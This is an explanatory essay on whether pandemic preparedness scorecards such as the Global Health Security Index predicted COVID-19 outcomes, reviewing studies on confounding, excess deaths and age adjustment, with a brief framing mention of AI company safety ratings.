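# Do preparedness scorecards predict performance in a crisis? Pandemic rankings and AI company safety ratings

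## What preparedness scorecards measure and what it would mean for one to predict

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) ranks 195 countries by how ready they are for epidemics and other biological threats, giving each a score from 0 to 100. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first edition on 24 October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm that collected the data. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) placed the United States first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The Netherlands, Australia and Canada came next, all a little above 75. The average for all countries was 40.2.

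COVID-19 followed within months. In February 2020, the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* presented the ranking to general readers, with the United States as the "most prepared" nation. By January 2021, only eight of 153 countries, including Britain, had a higher death rate than the United States, according to Axios' *Rich countries' pandemic preparedness failures*.

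A preparedness scorecard, such as the GHS Index, is a published score or ranking of how ready a country or organisation is for a future emergency. Researchers have tested the pandemic scores against COVID-19 and disagree about whether a high score means that a country will cope better. The same question arises for AI companies. Outside groups now grade them on safety, some undergo audits, and they publish policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. People read these grades, audits and policies as signs of how a company would act in an emergency.

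### How the GHS Index works

Cameron and colleagues grouped 140 questions into 85 subindicators, 34 indicators and six categories. Prevention includes laboratory security and vaccination rates. Detection and reporting covers laboratories, disease surveillance and trained epidemiologists. Rapid response covers plans, exercises and communication with the public, and the health system category covers staff, beds and access to care. In the international norms category, countries get credit for reporting, financing and cross-border agreements. Risk environment covers political stability, poverty, infrastructure and public confidence in government.

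Most of the questions have a yes or no answer, which limits the researcher's discretion. A few have tiers. A country that requires drug tests, background checks and mental fitness tests for people with access to dangerous pathogens gets 3 points on that question, and a country that requires only one of these gets 1. The analysts then convert answers to a common scale by subtracting the lowest possible or observed value and dividing by the range. In the example in Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021), a mark of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes 75. (Economist Impact is the later name for the part of the Economist group that does this work.)

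Category scores are weighted sums of indicator scores, and the overall score is a weighted sum of category scores. In 2019 the weights came from an international panel of experts. For the top two countries the figures were these:

| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 |
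| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 |
| International norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Overall | | 83.5 | 77.9 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the column reproduces the published totals. A total of 100 would mean the best possible result on these questions, not perfect readiness, and ranking first means only scoring higher than others that scored poorly. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (April 2020), an article by the index's staff, stated that the top American rank did not show that the country was adequately prepared.

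The index's category weights are a matter of judgement. For the second edition, in 2021, Economist Impact expanded the framework to 171 questions and 37 indicators and gave all six categories equal weight, on the grounds that the pandemic had unsettled expert opinion about which capacities matter most. It also re-scored the 2019 data on the new basis. GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) lists the re-scored category results, which average about 76, about seven points below the figure that made headlines. The US score for detection and reporting fell from 98.2 to 75.3, in a category that now included contact tracing and laboratory supply chains. Because the same country can have two different scores for the same year, anyone comparing studies of the index has to check which version each one used.

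The researchers used only public sources, including laws, government websites, reports to international bodies and news. Others can therefore check the scores, but a country gets no credit for a capacity it has not made public. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that some countries received a "no" for this reason even though they could probably run the standard laboratory tests. Around 110 researchers and reviewers spent more than 15,000 hours on the first edition. They also sent all 195 governments their preliminary results for comment, and 16 replied.

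Public documents also contain little evidence of how quickly countries respond. One question requires evidence that a country's emergency operations centre had, in the past year, started a response or an exercise within 120 minutes of identifying an emergency. Few governments publish such evidence. Cameron and colleagues say their method cannot capture the usual delay between identifying an emergency and responding to it. They wrote that an untested capacity is not enough and wanted to reward capacities that countries had tested in practice, but evidence of this was scarce. For 85 per cent of countries, they found no evidence of a completed simulation exercise on a biological threat with the World Health Organization (WHO) in the previous year. In the re-scored 2019 data, the United States itself scores 0 out of 100 for exercising its response plans.

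### The two official scorecards

Two older instruments come from the International Health Regulations, a binding 2005 agreement that requires 196 states to build the capacity to detect, report and respond to health emergencies.

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is voluntary. Under WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), a government first evaluates itself in 19 technical areas. A team of international experts then studies the result, visits the country, inspects sites and questions officials. The experts and the government agree on a level for each indicator, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). A country reaches a level only if it has every attribute of that level and of those below it, and it must support its answers with documents. The experts can see things that a researcher at a desk cannot, but the government helps decide its own score. WHO introduced the tool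 in 2016 and recommends repeating the evaluation every four to five years. Nepal's evaluation in late 2022 was the 118th, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of IHR core capacities of Nepal* (2023).

Every state fills in the compulsory State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool (SPAR) each year without an outside evaluator, and WHO passes the results to the World Health Assembly, its governing body. When COVID-19 began, the form had 24 indicators in 13 areas, and a second edition in 2021 raised this to 35 indicators in 15 areas. The National Academies, which are US scientific advisory bodies, describe the scale as running from 0 for no capacity to 100 for sustainable capacity. WHO warns in a note on the data, *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition (IHR SPAR 2021- )*, that states interpret the tool differently. Two states with the same score may therefore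 have different capacities.

If the GHS Index, the JEE and SPAR all measure preparedness, their scores should agree. Psychologists and statisticians call agreement between measures of the same thing convergent validity. Some agreement is built in here, because the GHS Index researchers took many of their answers from published JEE reports and gave countries points for completing and publishing one. Two scores can also agree closely and both be poor guides to what happens next. Predictive validity is how well a score matches later events, and establishing it requires comparing the score with those events.

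### Capacity, conduct and outcome

It helps to distinguish capacity from the later events a scorecard might predict, which are crisis conduct and crisis outcome. Capacity is what a body has in place beforehand, such as laboratories, plans and staff. Crisis conduct is what it does in the emergency: when it detects the problem, what it decides, what it discloses and how fast it acts. Crisis outcome is the harm that results.

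A preparedness scorecard can correctly describe a country's capacity without predicting its conduct or how many people will die in an epidemic. Suppose a country has excellent laboratories, a well-drilled emergency centre and a detailed pandemic plan. Its laboratories identify a new virus in January, but the health ministry, afraid for tourism, withholds the finding for three weeks, and by then the virus is in every large town. The country's conduct was poor despite its good capacity. When another virus arrives some years later, the ministry publishes the laboratory result the same day, opens the emergency centre within two hours and follows its plan. Thousands still die, because this virus spreads before people feel ill, a quarter of the population is over 65 and the neighbouring countries do nothing. A scorecard completed before either epidemic would have given the country the same high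 mark and would have correctly described its laboratories, emergency centre and plan.

In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues compare a preparedness score to an inspection of fire alarms. An inspector can establish that the alarms work, but not whether people will leave the building when they ring. A government can also plan around its own weak points. New Zealand scored 54.0 overall on the 2019 index, level with Hungary, and only 36.7 for detection and reporting. Rose and colleagues cite press reports that the country designed its COVID-19 strategy to avoid exposing the weaknesses the index had identified.

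Countries with nearly the same score can have very different outcomes. Thailand scored 73.2 and Sweden 72.1. By January 2021, Axios reported, Thailand had had 1 COVID-19 death per million people and Sweden 1,078. The scores are too close to explain that gap, but the gap alone does not show whether Sweden did worse because it acted badly, had an older population or was less lucky.

Saying that a preparedness score predicted performance can mean that countries with higher scores acted sooner and better, or that fewer of their people died. Researchers have tended to use deaths because they are much easier to count than good decisions. A weak link between scores and deaths could arise because the capacities being scored were useless, because governments failed to use them, or because age, geography and chance outweighed their effect.

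### Correlation, regression and confounders

A correlation coefficient, usually written r, describes how closely two quantities move together in a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points all lie on a rising line, at −1 they all lie on a falling line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Here are five invented countries after an invented epidemic:

| Country | Income | Preparedness score | Deaths per 100,000 |
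|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 20 | 60 |
| B | Low | 30 | 40 |
| C | High | 60 | 130 |
| D | High | 70 | 110 |
| E | High | 80 | 90 |

For these five countries, the correlation (r) between score and deaths is 0.73. The better-prepared countries tended to have more deaths, so preparedness looks useless or worse. A regression coefficient also shows how large the difference is in real units. In a straight-line fit, each extra point of score goes with about one more death per 100,000 people.

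Among countries with similar incomes, higher scores go with fewer deaths. Ten more points go with 20 fewer deaths per 100,000 between the two poor countries and at each step among the three rich ones. When a regression includes income, the coefficient for the score changes from positive to −2, or two fewer deaths per 100,000 for each point. Income is a confounder in this example, meaning that it affects both the score and the outcome. Rich countries can pay for laboratories, which raises their scores, and their people live longer, so more of them are at an age when the disease kills.

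A confounder can also produce a correlation without a causal link. If rich countries had higher scores and better hospitals, and only the hospitals saved lives, countries with high scores would have fewer deaths even though nothing on the scorecard had helped. Adjusting for income would reveal this, but analysts can adjust only for factors that someone has measured, and they can disagree about which to include.

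With only five countries, a link could also easily arise by chance. For the first regression above, without income, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from roughly −0.8 to 2.8 deaths per point. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no link. The p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance if there were none, is about 0.17, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only when it is below 0.05. Statistical significance doesn't measure how strong a link is. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so a score with a correlation of −0.5 with deaths would account for a quarter of the variation in deaths between countries. That might be useful to a donor choosing among a hundred countries, but it would be of little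 use for forecasting what happens in one of them.

Cameron and colleagues report that the index correlates with national income per person (r = 0.44) and more strongly with a United Nations index of how well governments provide services online (r = 0.78). They attribute the second correlation to their reliance on public documents. That correlation complicates any later test, I would guess more than the one with income does, because a government that is good at publishing its plans may also be good at reporting its deaths.

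### Counting the dead

Official COVID-19 death counts depend on testing, on doctors who certify causes of death and on offices that collect the certificates, so countries where these are weak miss many deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which under-reporting by a factor of 50 to 100 was common in countries with weaker testing and surveillance. Laboratories and surveillance also raise a preparedness score, so a comparison based on official deaths can make prepared countries look worse because they count more of their deaths.

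Excess mortality avoids part of the problem. It is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. If 50,000 people usually die in a country each year and 58,000 die in a pandemic year, its excess mortality is 8,000, regardless of the causes recorded on death certificates. The figure includes people who died because hospitals were full. Calculating it still requires an estimate of the normal number and, where governments do not register all deaths, a model of the actual number. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, WHO and *The Economist* have each produced estimates.

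Age is the other large problem, since COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones. Age standardisation adjusts death rates so that countries with older and younger populations can be compared. The direct method applies each country's death rate in each age group to one common population. Most countries lack the necessary COVID-19 figures by age, so Ledesma and colleagues use an indirect method. They calculate each country's expected deaths by applying the United States' death rate at each age to the number of people of that age in the country. They then divide the country's actual excess deaths by the expected number. A ratio above 1 means the country did worse than the United States would have done with the same population.

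In an invented example, two countries have a million people each, and a reference country lost 20 in every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 in every 100,000 people aged 65 or over. At those rates, the expected number of deaths is 2,160 in the older country, where 20 per cent of people are 65 or over, and 592 in the younger one, where 4 per cent are. If the older country actually lost 1,800 people and the younger one 900, the older country's crude death rate is twice as high. But its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.83, against 1.52 for the younger country, so the younger country did worse after adjusting for age.

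The infection-fatality ratio is a narrower measure. It is the number of deaths divided by the number of infections, including those no test detected. Researchers usually estimate infections from blood surveys for antibodies. A country's death rate is the share of people infected multiplied by this ratio. A country therefore loses 100 people per 100,000 if 20 per cent of its population catch the virus and 0.5 per cent of those infected die, or if 5 per cent catch it and 2 per cent of them die. Early detection and rapid response should mainly reduce the number of infections, while hospitals mainly affect how many infected people survive, so a scorecard could predict infections well and survival badly, or the reverse.

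## The view that the pandemic rankings failed

Many researchers who compared the scores with pandemic outcomes concluded that they predicted both infections and deaths poorly. COVID-19 was the GHS Index's first real global test. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) observed in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* that the index had failed this test according to most published analyses. The early evidence came from simple correlations, which are easy to criticise. But later researchers adjusted for age, income, climate and uncounted deaths and still didn't find the expected link, which makes this view much harder to dismiss.

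### The first comparisons

If the scores predicted performance, countries with higher ones should have found their first COVID-19 case sooner and lost fewer people. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested both expectations using the GHS Index and an average of each country's JEE results. The two scores correlated closely with each other (r = 0.82), partly because the GHS Index draws on JEE reports. Higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. The scores accounted for 10 and 14 per cent of the variation in deaths, respectively.

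Old age explains much of the positive correlation between preparedness scores and deaths. When Haider and colleagues included the share of people aged 65 and over in a regression, each extra percentage point was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths. Neither preparedness score had a significant effect, so adjusting for age removed the apparent harm but did not reveal a benefit. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that better-prepared countries had more complete death records, which may also explain some of the correlation.

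Detection is a more interesting test, because finding a first case is close to what the scorecards measure. Haider and colleagues studied the period up to 20 February 2020, when every first case outside China still came from travel to China. A country with many flights from Wuhan might find a case early even with mediocre laboratories, so they used air passenger data to estimate each country's risk of importing the virus. Among the 26 countries that had reported cases by then, this risk explained about 63 per cent of the variation in detection dates. That figure excludes Nepal, which found a case within 25 days despite its low risk. The GHS Index's detection score added almost nothing to the explanation. Countries with higher JEE scores tended to detect cases slightly earlier (p = 0.02), but Haider and colleagues considered the score's predictive value minimal. Only two of the 26 countries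 were in the index's lowest band, so the comparison provides little evidence about the countries where weak laboratories worried people most.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich. They ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020 and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the GHS Index, came first. The index's top three countries, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, came 32nd, 35th and last. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to rank lower on pandemic performance (rank correlation −0.41, p = 0.013).

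This comparison is weaker than it looks. Recovery rates make up a quarter of the ranking, and the figures used, 124 per cent for New Zealand and 0.45 per cent for the United Kingdom, can't describe what happened to patients. The comparison also dates from the middle of May 2020, when the virus had hit western Europe and the north-eastern United States hard but had barely reached many other places.

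### The 177-country study

*All Bets Are Off for Measuring Pandemic Preparedness*, published by Think Global Health in June 2020, reported that three standard measures did not predict how countries fared. Some of the same researchers later worked on the most thorough test, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), which covered 177 countries from 1 January 2020 to 30 September 2021 and dealt with several of the faults in the early comparisons.

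Its data came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which had produced daily estimates of infections and deaths. The institute had raised countries' death counts where excess mortality suggested that they were missing deaths. It estimated infections from deaths, hospital patients and reported cases, and used antibody surveys to work out how many infections lay behind each of these. The results are modelled figures, and some are very uncertain. The estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. (A figure above 1,000 is possible because people can catch the virus twice.)

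Bollyky and colleagues treated infections and deaths per infection as separate outcomes. Taiwan and Vietnam kept infections low, but a high share of those infected died, while the reverse was true in Georgia and Qatar.

In the first stage, they estimated what each country's results would have been if it had matched the world average on factors that might distort the comparison. For infections, these were:

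- the season, measured by the changing risk of pneumonia;
- income per person;
- population density;
- the share of people living less than 100 metres above sea level;
- the number of local bat species that host related coronaviruses, as a rough sign of earlier exposure to similar viruses.

For deaths per infection, they removed the effect of age by the indirect method. They then adjusted for income, density, the bat measure, body-mass index, smoking, air pollution, chronic lung disease and cancer.

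The second stage compared these adjusted results with 28 indicators, one at a time. Twelve measured preparedness: the overall GHS Index and JEE scores, and the components of each. The rest covered government, society, and health care, such as hospital beds and spending.

At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one useless indicator in 20 will look significant by chance, so testing 28 useless ones would produce one or two false discoveries on average. To guard against this, Bollyky and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an indicator had to reach p < 0.0018 to count as significant.

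None of the preparedness measures was associated with infections or deaths per infection, whether they used the overall scores or the parts on prevention, detection and response. If the study had tested only the overall scores, a defender of the index could have blamed the weighting, arguing that a poor total hid a good detection score. The measures of health-care capacity were not associated with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but, on these estimates, also had low adjusted rates of infection and of death among the infected. Bollyky and colleagues concluded that a high ranking had been neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

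They also estimated how much of the variation between countries each background factor explained. Age structure explained 46.7 per cent of the variation in deaths per infection, income 3.1 per cent and body-mass index 1.1 per cent, while 44.4 per cent remained unexplained. Living at low altitude explained 5.4 per cent of the variation in infections, income 4.2 per cent and the season 2.1 per cent, while 60.6 per cent remained unexplained. The published shares for infections add up to 100 only if they include two measures of trust, at 7.4 and 16.5 per cent, and those measures do not overlap. If they do overlap, the unexplained share is larger.

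### Trust as the missing ingredient

The study did find that fewer people caught the virus in countries where more people told surveys that most people can be trusted, or that they had confidence in their government. Both links passed the strict threshold, and both held in the first ten months of the pandemic, before vaccines. Neither kind of trust was significantly linked to deaths per infection, which makes sense if trust works by making people more willing to keep their distance and stay at home when they are ill.

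Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many fewer infections there would have been if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust, about the 75th percentile. If the links were causal, the world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections with Danish trust in government and 40.3 per cent fewer with Danish trust in other people. They then looked at how trust might have reduced infections. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, higher trust of both kinds was associated with higher vaccination rates. Less corruption was also associated with higher vaccination rates, and with larger falls in how much people moved around.

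The 40 per cent figure calls for more caution than the null result beside it. Because the researchers tested each indicator alone, their estimate for trust includes the effects of anything correlated with it, and low trust between people is closely correlated with income inequality and corruption. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their neighbours and government behaved in the pandemic, and a successful response could have raised their trust. Bollyky and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causes.

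The economist Alex Tabarrok and his co-author Robert Tucker Omberg studied the same index and disagreed with the previous pair about trust. They asked whether preparation made the pandemic less severe or shorter. Marginal Revolution's *Is it Possible to Prepare for a Pandemic?*, a summary on an economics blog, gives their answer as "No". It illustrates this with daily deaths per million in the United States, which ranked first on the GHS Index, and Equatorial Guinea, which ranked last. They concede that this comparison could mislead, since the two populations differ and Equatorial Guinea may have missed many deaths. So they added demographic controls, tested the index's separate parts, looked at the timing of deaths and replaced reported deaths with excess deaths. Almost no form of preparedness helped in any of these checks. Using excess deaths partly addresses under-reporting, though some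 of those figures are modelled.

Tabarrok and Omberg found that neither a lack of trust nor individualism explained America's poor results. General state capacity, meaning a government's overall ability to get things done, was one of the few things that did seem to help. Bollyky and colleagues, however, had found no significant link between government effectiveness and either outcome. The two teams agree that the preparedness scores did not predict results, but they disagree about what would have. This is a problem for anyone who wants to repair the index by adding a question on trust, because the evidence against the old questions is better than the evidence for any particular new one.

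### Preparedness scores for American states

Countries differ in many ways besides preparedness, including their leaders, borders and ways of certifying deaths. American states are easier to compare because they share a national government and a system of death statistics. Two indices had scored them before the pandemic. The National Health Security Preparedness Index (NHSPI) combines 129 measures, and the index from Trust for America's Health (TFAH), a health policy group, uses ten. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared both indices with COVID-19 deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia during three periods of 2020. The indices agreed moderately with each other (r = 0.63).

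The table shows the difference in deaths per 100,000 people associated with one extra point on each index, with p-values in brackets. One point is a large difference, because the states' NHSPI scores ranged only from 5.7 to 7.5. The last row is a simple sum of the three periods.

| Period of 2020 | NHSPI, excess deaths | NHSPI, reported deaths | TFAH, excess deaths | TFAH, reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
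| March to May | +21.14 (0.078) | +21.65 (0.042) | +9.91 (0.096) | +10.73 (0.041) |
| June to September | −18.52 (0.029) | −6.11 (0.319) | −4.28 (0.315) | +1.55 (0.610) |
| October to December | −16.83 (0.132) | −9.64 (0.374) | −3.81 (0.494) | −0.85 (0.874) |
| Sum | −14.21 | +5.90 | +1.82 | +11.43 |

In the spring, states with higher preparedness scores had more deaths. Boyce thinks it unlikely that preparation caused this. The virus reached the Northeast early, when doctors knew least about it, and several states there had high scores. From June, higher scores were mostly associated with fewer deaths, and this association was statistically significant in one case, between the NHSPI and excess deaths in the summer. Boyce suggests that capacities may matter less during a lockdown, which is a blunt measure, and more once a state reopens and has to trace and contain outbreaks.

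That idea is reasonable, but the table supports it only weakly. None of its 12 tests meets the significance threshold of about 0.004 that a Bonferroni correction would set. Over the full ten months, even the direction of the association depends on the choice of index and death count. The regressions also don't adjust for age or any other confounder. Earlier, *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index* (Keim and Lovallo, 2021) found no significant link between the NHSPI and excess deaths from March to August 2020, even though the states it compared share a national government.

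### How the whole literature divides

Counting studies helps avoid cherry-picking. In *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) searched five databases and found 20 studies that compared the GHS Index with COVID-19 results. Many examined more than one result.

| What the studies examined | Studies | No significant link | Higher score, higher figure | Higher score, lower figure |
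|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (cases and tests) | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Transmission | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Deaths among known cases | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths in the population | 12 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Recovery and vaccination | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 13 findings on deaths in the population, the subject of most of the argument, go against the index, and seven of those ten link higher scores to more deaths. The row has 13 findings from 12 studies because Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, appears in two columns. Goldschmidt's result for the larger European Union countries and Britain depended on the date. Higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52), had no correlation with them by the end of 2020, and went with lower death rates by July 2021 (−0.55).

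Transmission is the exception in the table. Three of the four studies found slower spread in countries with higher scores. Four studies are not many, but early detection and rapid response should affect the speed of spread before they affect anything else, so someone who thinks the index is worthless has to explain this result.

A count like this gives a crude correlation the same weight as a careful regression. Prasiska and colleagues count the study by Haider and colleagues among the seven linking high scores to more deaths, although that link disappeared when Haider's team accounted for age. The detection row is hard to interpret because it mixes confirmed case counts with testing rates, and a high case count can mean a bad epidemic or good laboratories. The 20 studies also leave out the 177-country study, which would strengthen the case against the index on deaths and add a much larger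 null result to the small studies of transmission.

Surprisingly, the self-assessed SPAR scores have a better record. Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed nine studies in *Learning from COVID-19* (2025) and reported that higher SPAR scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, although some high-scoring countries had many deaths. They reported that this association weakened as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt and Boyce found the opposite pattern, in which higher scores went with worse outcomes at first and the link improved later. If preparedness had one real and steady effect, its timing should not depend on the choice of scorecard.

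### What a null result leaves open

Keim and Lovallo see little use in a health index that has no proven link with health outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues recommend investing in public communication and work with local communities, especially where trust has been low. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* quotes a call for a "fundamental reassessment" of the measures from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review of the pandemic.

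The evidence supports the critics on forecasting. Someone who used the 2019 ranking to predict which countries would lose the fewest people would not have done well. The laboratories may have helped in some way that the data cannot show, but that possibility is no use to a forecaster.

These results do not settle whether the capacities themselves were useless. Keim and Lovallo write that their study does not "prove the null hypothesis", meaning that a failure to find a link does not establish that there is none. In Haider and colleagues' regression, the confidence interval for the GHS Index runs from 2 per cent fewer deaths per extra point to 1 per cent more. For two countries 20 points apart, such as Sweden and the Czech Republic, that allows for anything from about a third fewer deaths to about a fifth more in the higher-scoring one. The study could therefore have missed a capacity that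 prevented a third of deaths, which would be among the best investments a health ministry could make.

The 177-country study has more data, but some of its safeguards make a real benefit harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction protects against false discoveries but also misses some true ones. The first stage of the two-stage method attributes to income whatever income and preparedness have in common, so a real effect of preparedness would look smaller in the second stage. Most of the variation in infections is unexplained, and unmeasured causes could easily hide a moderate effect.

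Comparisons between countries also miss benefits that cross borders. Tabarrok and Omberg make this point about vaccines, which mattered more than anything else and depended more on the world's readiness than on any one country's. If a well-prepared country helps develop a vaccine that other countries use, the lives saved abroad narrow the gap in outcomes between it and them. Tabarrok and Omberg therefore favour investing in vaccine candidates before a pandemic starts. They also stress that they tested preparedness, not whether pandemic policy mattered.

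COVID-19 was also only one disease. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared JEE scores in 96 countries with several health outcomes. The scores were of little use for predicting COVID-19 results, but countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia after adjustment for age and urbanisation (p = 0.016). The researchers did not adjust this comparison for national income, and rich countries treat pneumonia better for many reasons unrelated to emergency plans. Neither this result nor the null result for COVID-19 settles whether the JEE measures something useful.

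## The view that the comparison was faulty

Some researchers, including several who work on the GHS Index, think the early studies compared countries unfairly. Well-prepared countries record more of their COVID-19 deaths, and they tend to have older populations, in which the virus kills more people. Either fact could make a useful capacity look useless or even harmful. A fair test would therefore include unrecorded deaths and adjust for age. When researchers did both, the apparent harm disappeared, and in some studies higher scores went with fewer deaths. Confidence in that benefit depends largely on estimates of deaths in countries that keep poor records.

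### How a useful capacity can look harmful

A country's reported death rate is its true death rate multiplied by the share of deaths it records. Preparedness might lower the true rate and raise the recorded share. If the effect on recording is larger, the better-prepared country reports a higher death rate even though its true rate is lower.

The figures in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* suggest that this happened. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues divided each country's reported COVID-19 deaths by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimate of all its COVID-19 deaths. By the end of 2021, the high-income region had recorded about 75 per cent of its deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. Among countries with similar incomes, a score 10 per cent higher (say, 55 instead of 50) went with death records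 that were about 11 per cent more complete. In the first 100 days of a country's epidemic, the same difference in score went with about 7 per cent fewer deaths, recorded or not. Together, these figures imply about 3 per cent more reported deaths (0.93 × 1.11 ≈ 1.03), which is what the researchers found when they used the official counts. The 7 per cent estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no effect, but better recording would be enough to hide a benefit of that size.

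Age pushes in the same direction. Ledesma and colleagues, in the 2023 study, adjust for it by dividing actual by expected deaths, and call the result the comparative mortality ratio:

comparative mortality ratio = D ÷ Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

D is the country's excess deaths, uᵢ is a reference country's COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people in that group in the country being compared. The sum over all age groups is the expected number of deaths.

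Two invented countries each have 10 million people. In the reference country, 50 in every 100,000 people under 65 died, as did 1,500 in every 100,000 people aged 65 or over.

| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
| Reported deaths | 18,360 | 2,940 |
| All excess deaths | 20,400 | 14,700 |
| Expected deaths | 34,000 | 12,250 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.6 | 1.2 |

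Judged by reported deaths, the prepared country did six times as badly as the unprepared one. Including unrecorded deaths reduces the gap to about 1.4 times. At the reference country's death rates for each age group, the prepared country would have lost 4,000 younger people and 30,000 older people. It lost far fewer, while the unprepared country lost more than expected. After correcting for both unrecorded deaths and age, the prepared country did twice as well as the unprepared one.

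*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* looked for both errors in the first wave. For 85 countries, Markovic and colleagues measured severity as the rate at which infected people died divided by the rate at which they recovered, which does not depend on how fast the virus spreads. The GHS Index categories had stronger positive correlations with severity than any other variable when each was tested alone. When the researchers used regression and machine-learning methods to consider many variables together, old age was by far the most important. The virus's early arrival also mattered, perhaps because the first countries had no time to learn from others. The detection category kept a small link with higher severity, which better recording of COVID-19 deaths could explain. In the 59 countries with data on excess deaths, higher scores were no longer linked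 to worse outcomes. Higher-scoring countries also had fewer excess deaths that officials had not attributed to COVID-19.

None of these methods showed directly that high scores protected anyone. Markovic and colleagues argue that high-scoring countries should have had more excess deaths, because their people were older and the virus reached them earlier. They did not, so the researchers infer that something must have compensated, plausibly better medical care. That may be right, but almost any other advantage of rich countries would also fit the result.

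### The 2023 study of excess deaths

Ledesma and colleagues found the expected benefit after adjusting for age. They took IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries from January 2020 to December 2021 and used the United States as the reference country. Before the adjustment, the correlation between the index and the excess death rate was 0.11 (p = 0.14), so there was little sign of harm once the figures included unrecorded deaths. After it, the correlation was −0.39 (p < 0.0001), which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. Both correlations use the same excess deaths, so the age adjustment explains the entire change.

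The ratios ranged from −0.33, in a country with fewer deaths than in normal times, to 14.3, with a population-weighted average of 1.79. A ratio of 1 doesn't correspond exactly to American performance, because the American rates come from official COVID-19 deaths up to April 2022, not from excess deaths up to the end of 2021. This has little effect on comparisons between countries, since the same rates apply to all of them.

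The choice of reference country could matter more. Ledesma and colleagues tried each of the other 21 countries for which they had deaths by age and got nearly identical ratios (correlations of 0.98 to 1). But all 22 countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. There is some evidence that COVID-19 death rates rise less steeply with age in poorer countries, and the researchers could not use the available reference countries to test how that affects the ratios.

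They then adjusted for national income. The table shows the correlations before this adjustment. For the adjusted results, it shows the change in the mortality ratio for each additional five points on the index.

| Category | Correlation | Change per 5 points, adjusted for income | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | −0.32 | −0.11 | 0.019 |
| Detection and reporting | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0.031 |
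| Rapid response | −0.34 | −0.19 | 0.011 |
| Health system | −0.29 | −0.10 | 0.029 |
| International norms | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.0055 |
| Risk environment | −0.59 | −0.30 | <0.0001 |
| Overall score | −0.39 | −0.21 | 0.0015 |

If the relation is linear, as the regression assumes, a country scoring 20 points higher than another would have a ratio 0.84 lower, a large benefit when the average ratio is 1.79. The confidence interval for the overall coefficient is −0.37 to −0.06 per five points, though the abstract gives a slightly narrower one.

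The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures and, like Bollyky and colleagues, used a Bonferroni correction, which lowered their threshold for significance to p < 0.0009. They say their confidence intervals include this correction, and on that basis they count every category except the health system as linked to fewer deaths. But by the p-values in the same table, only the risk environment category meets the threshold, and the overall score narrowly misses it.

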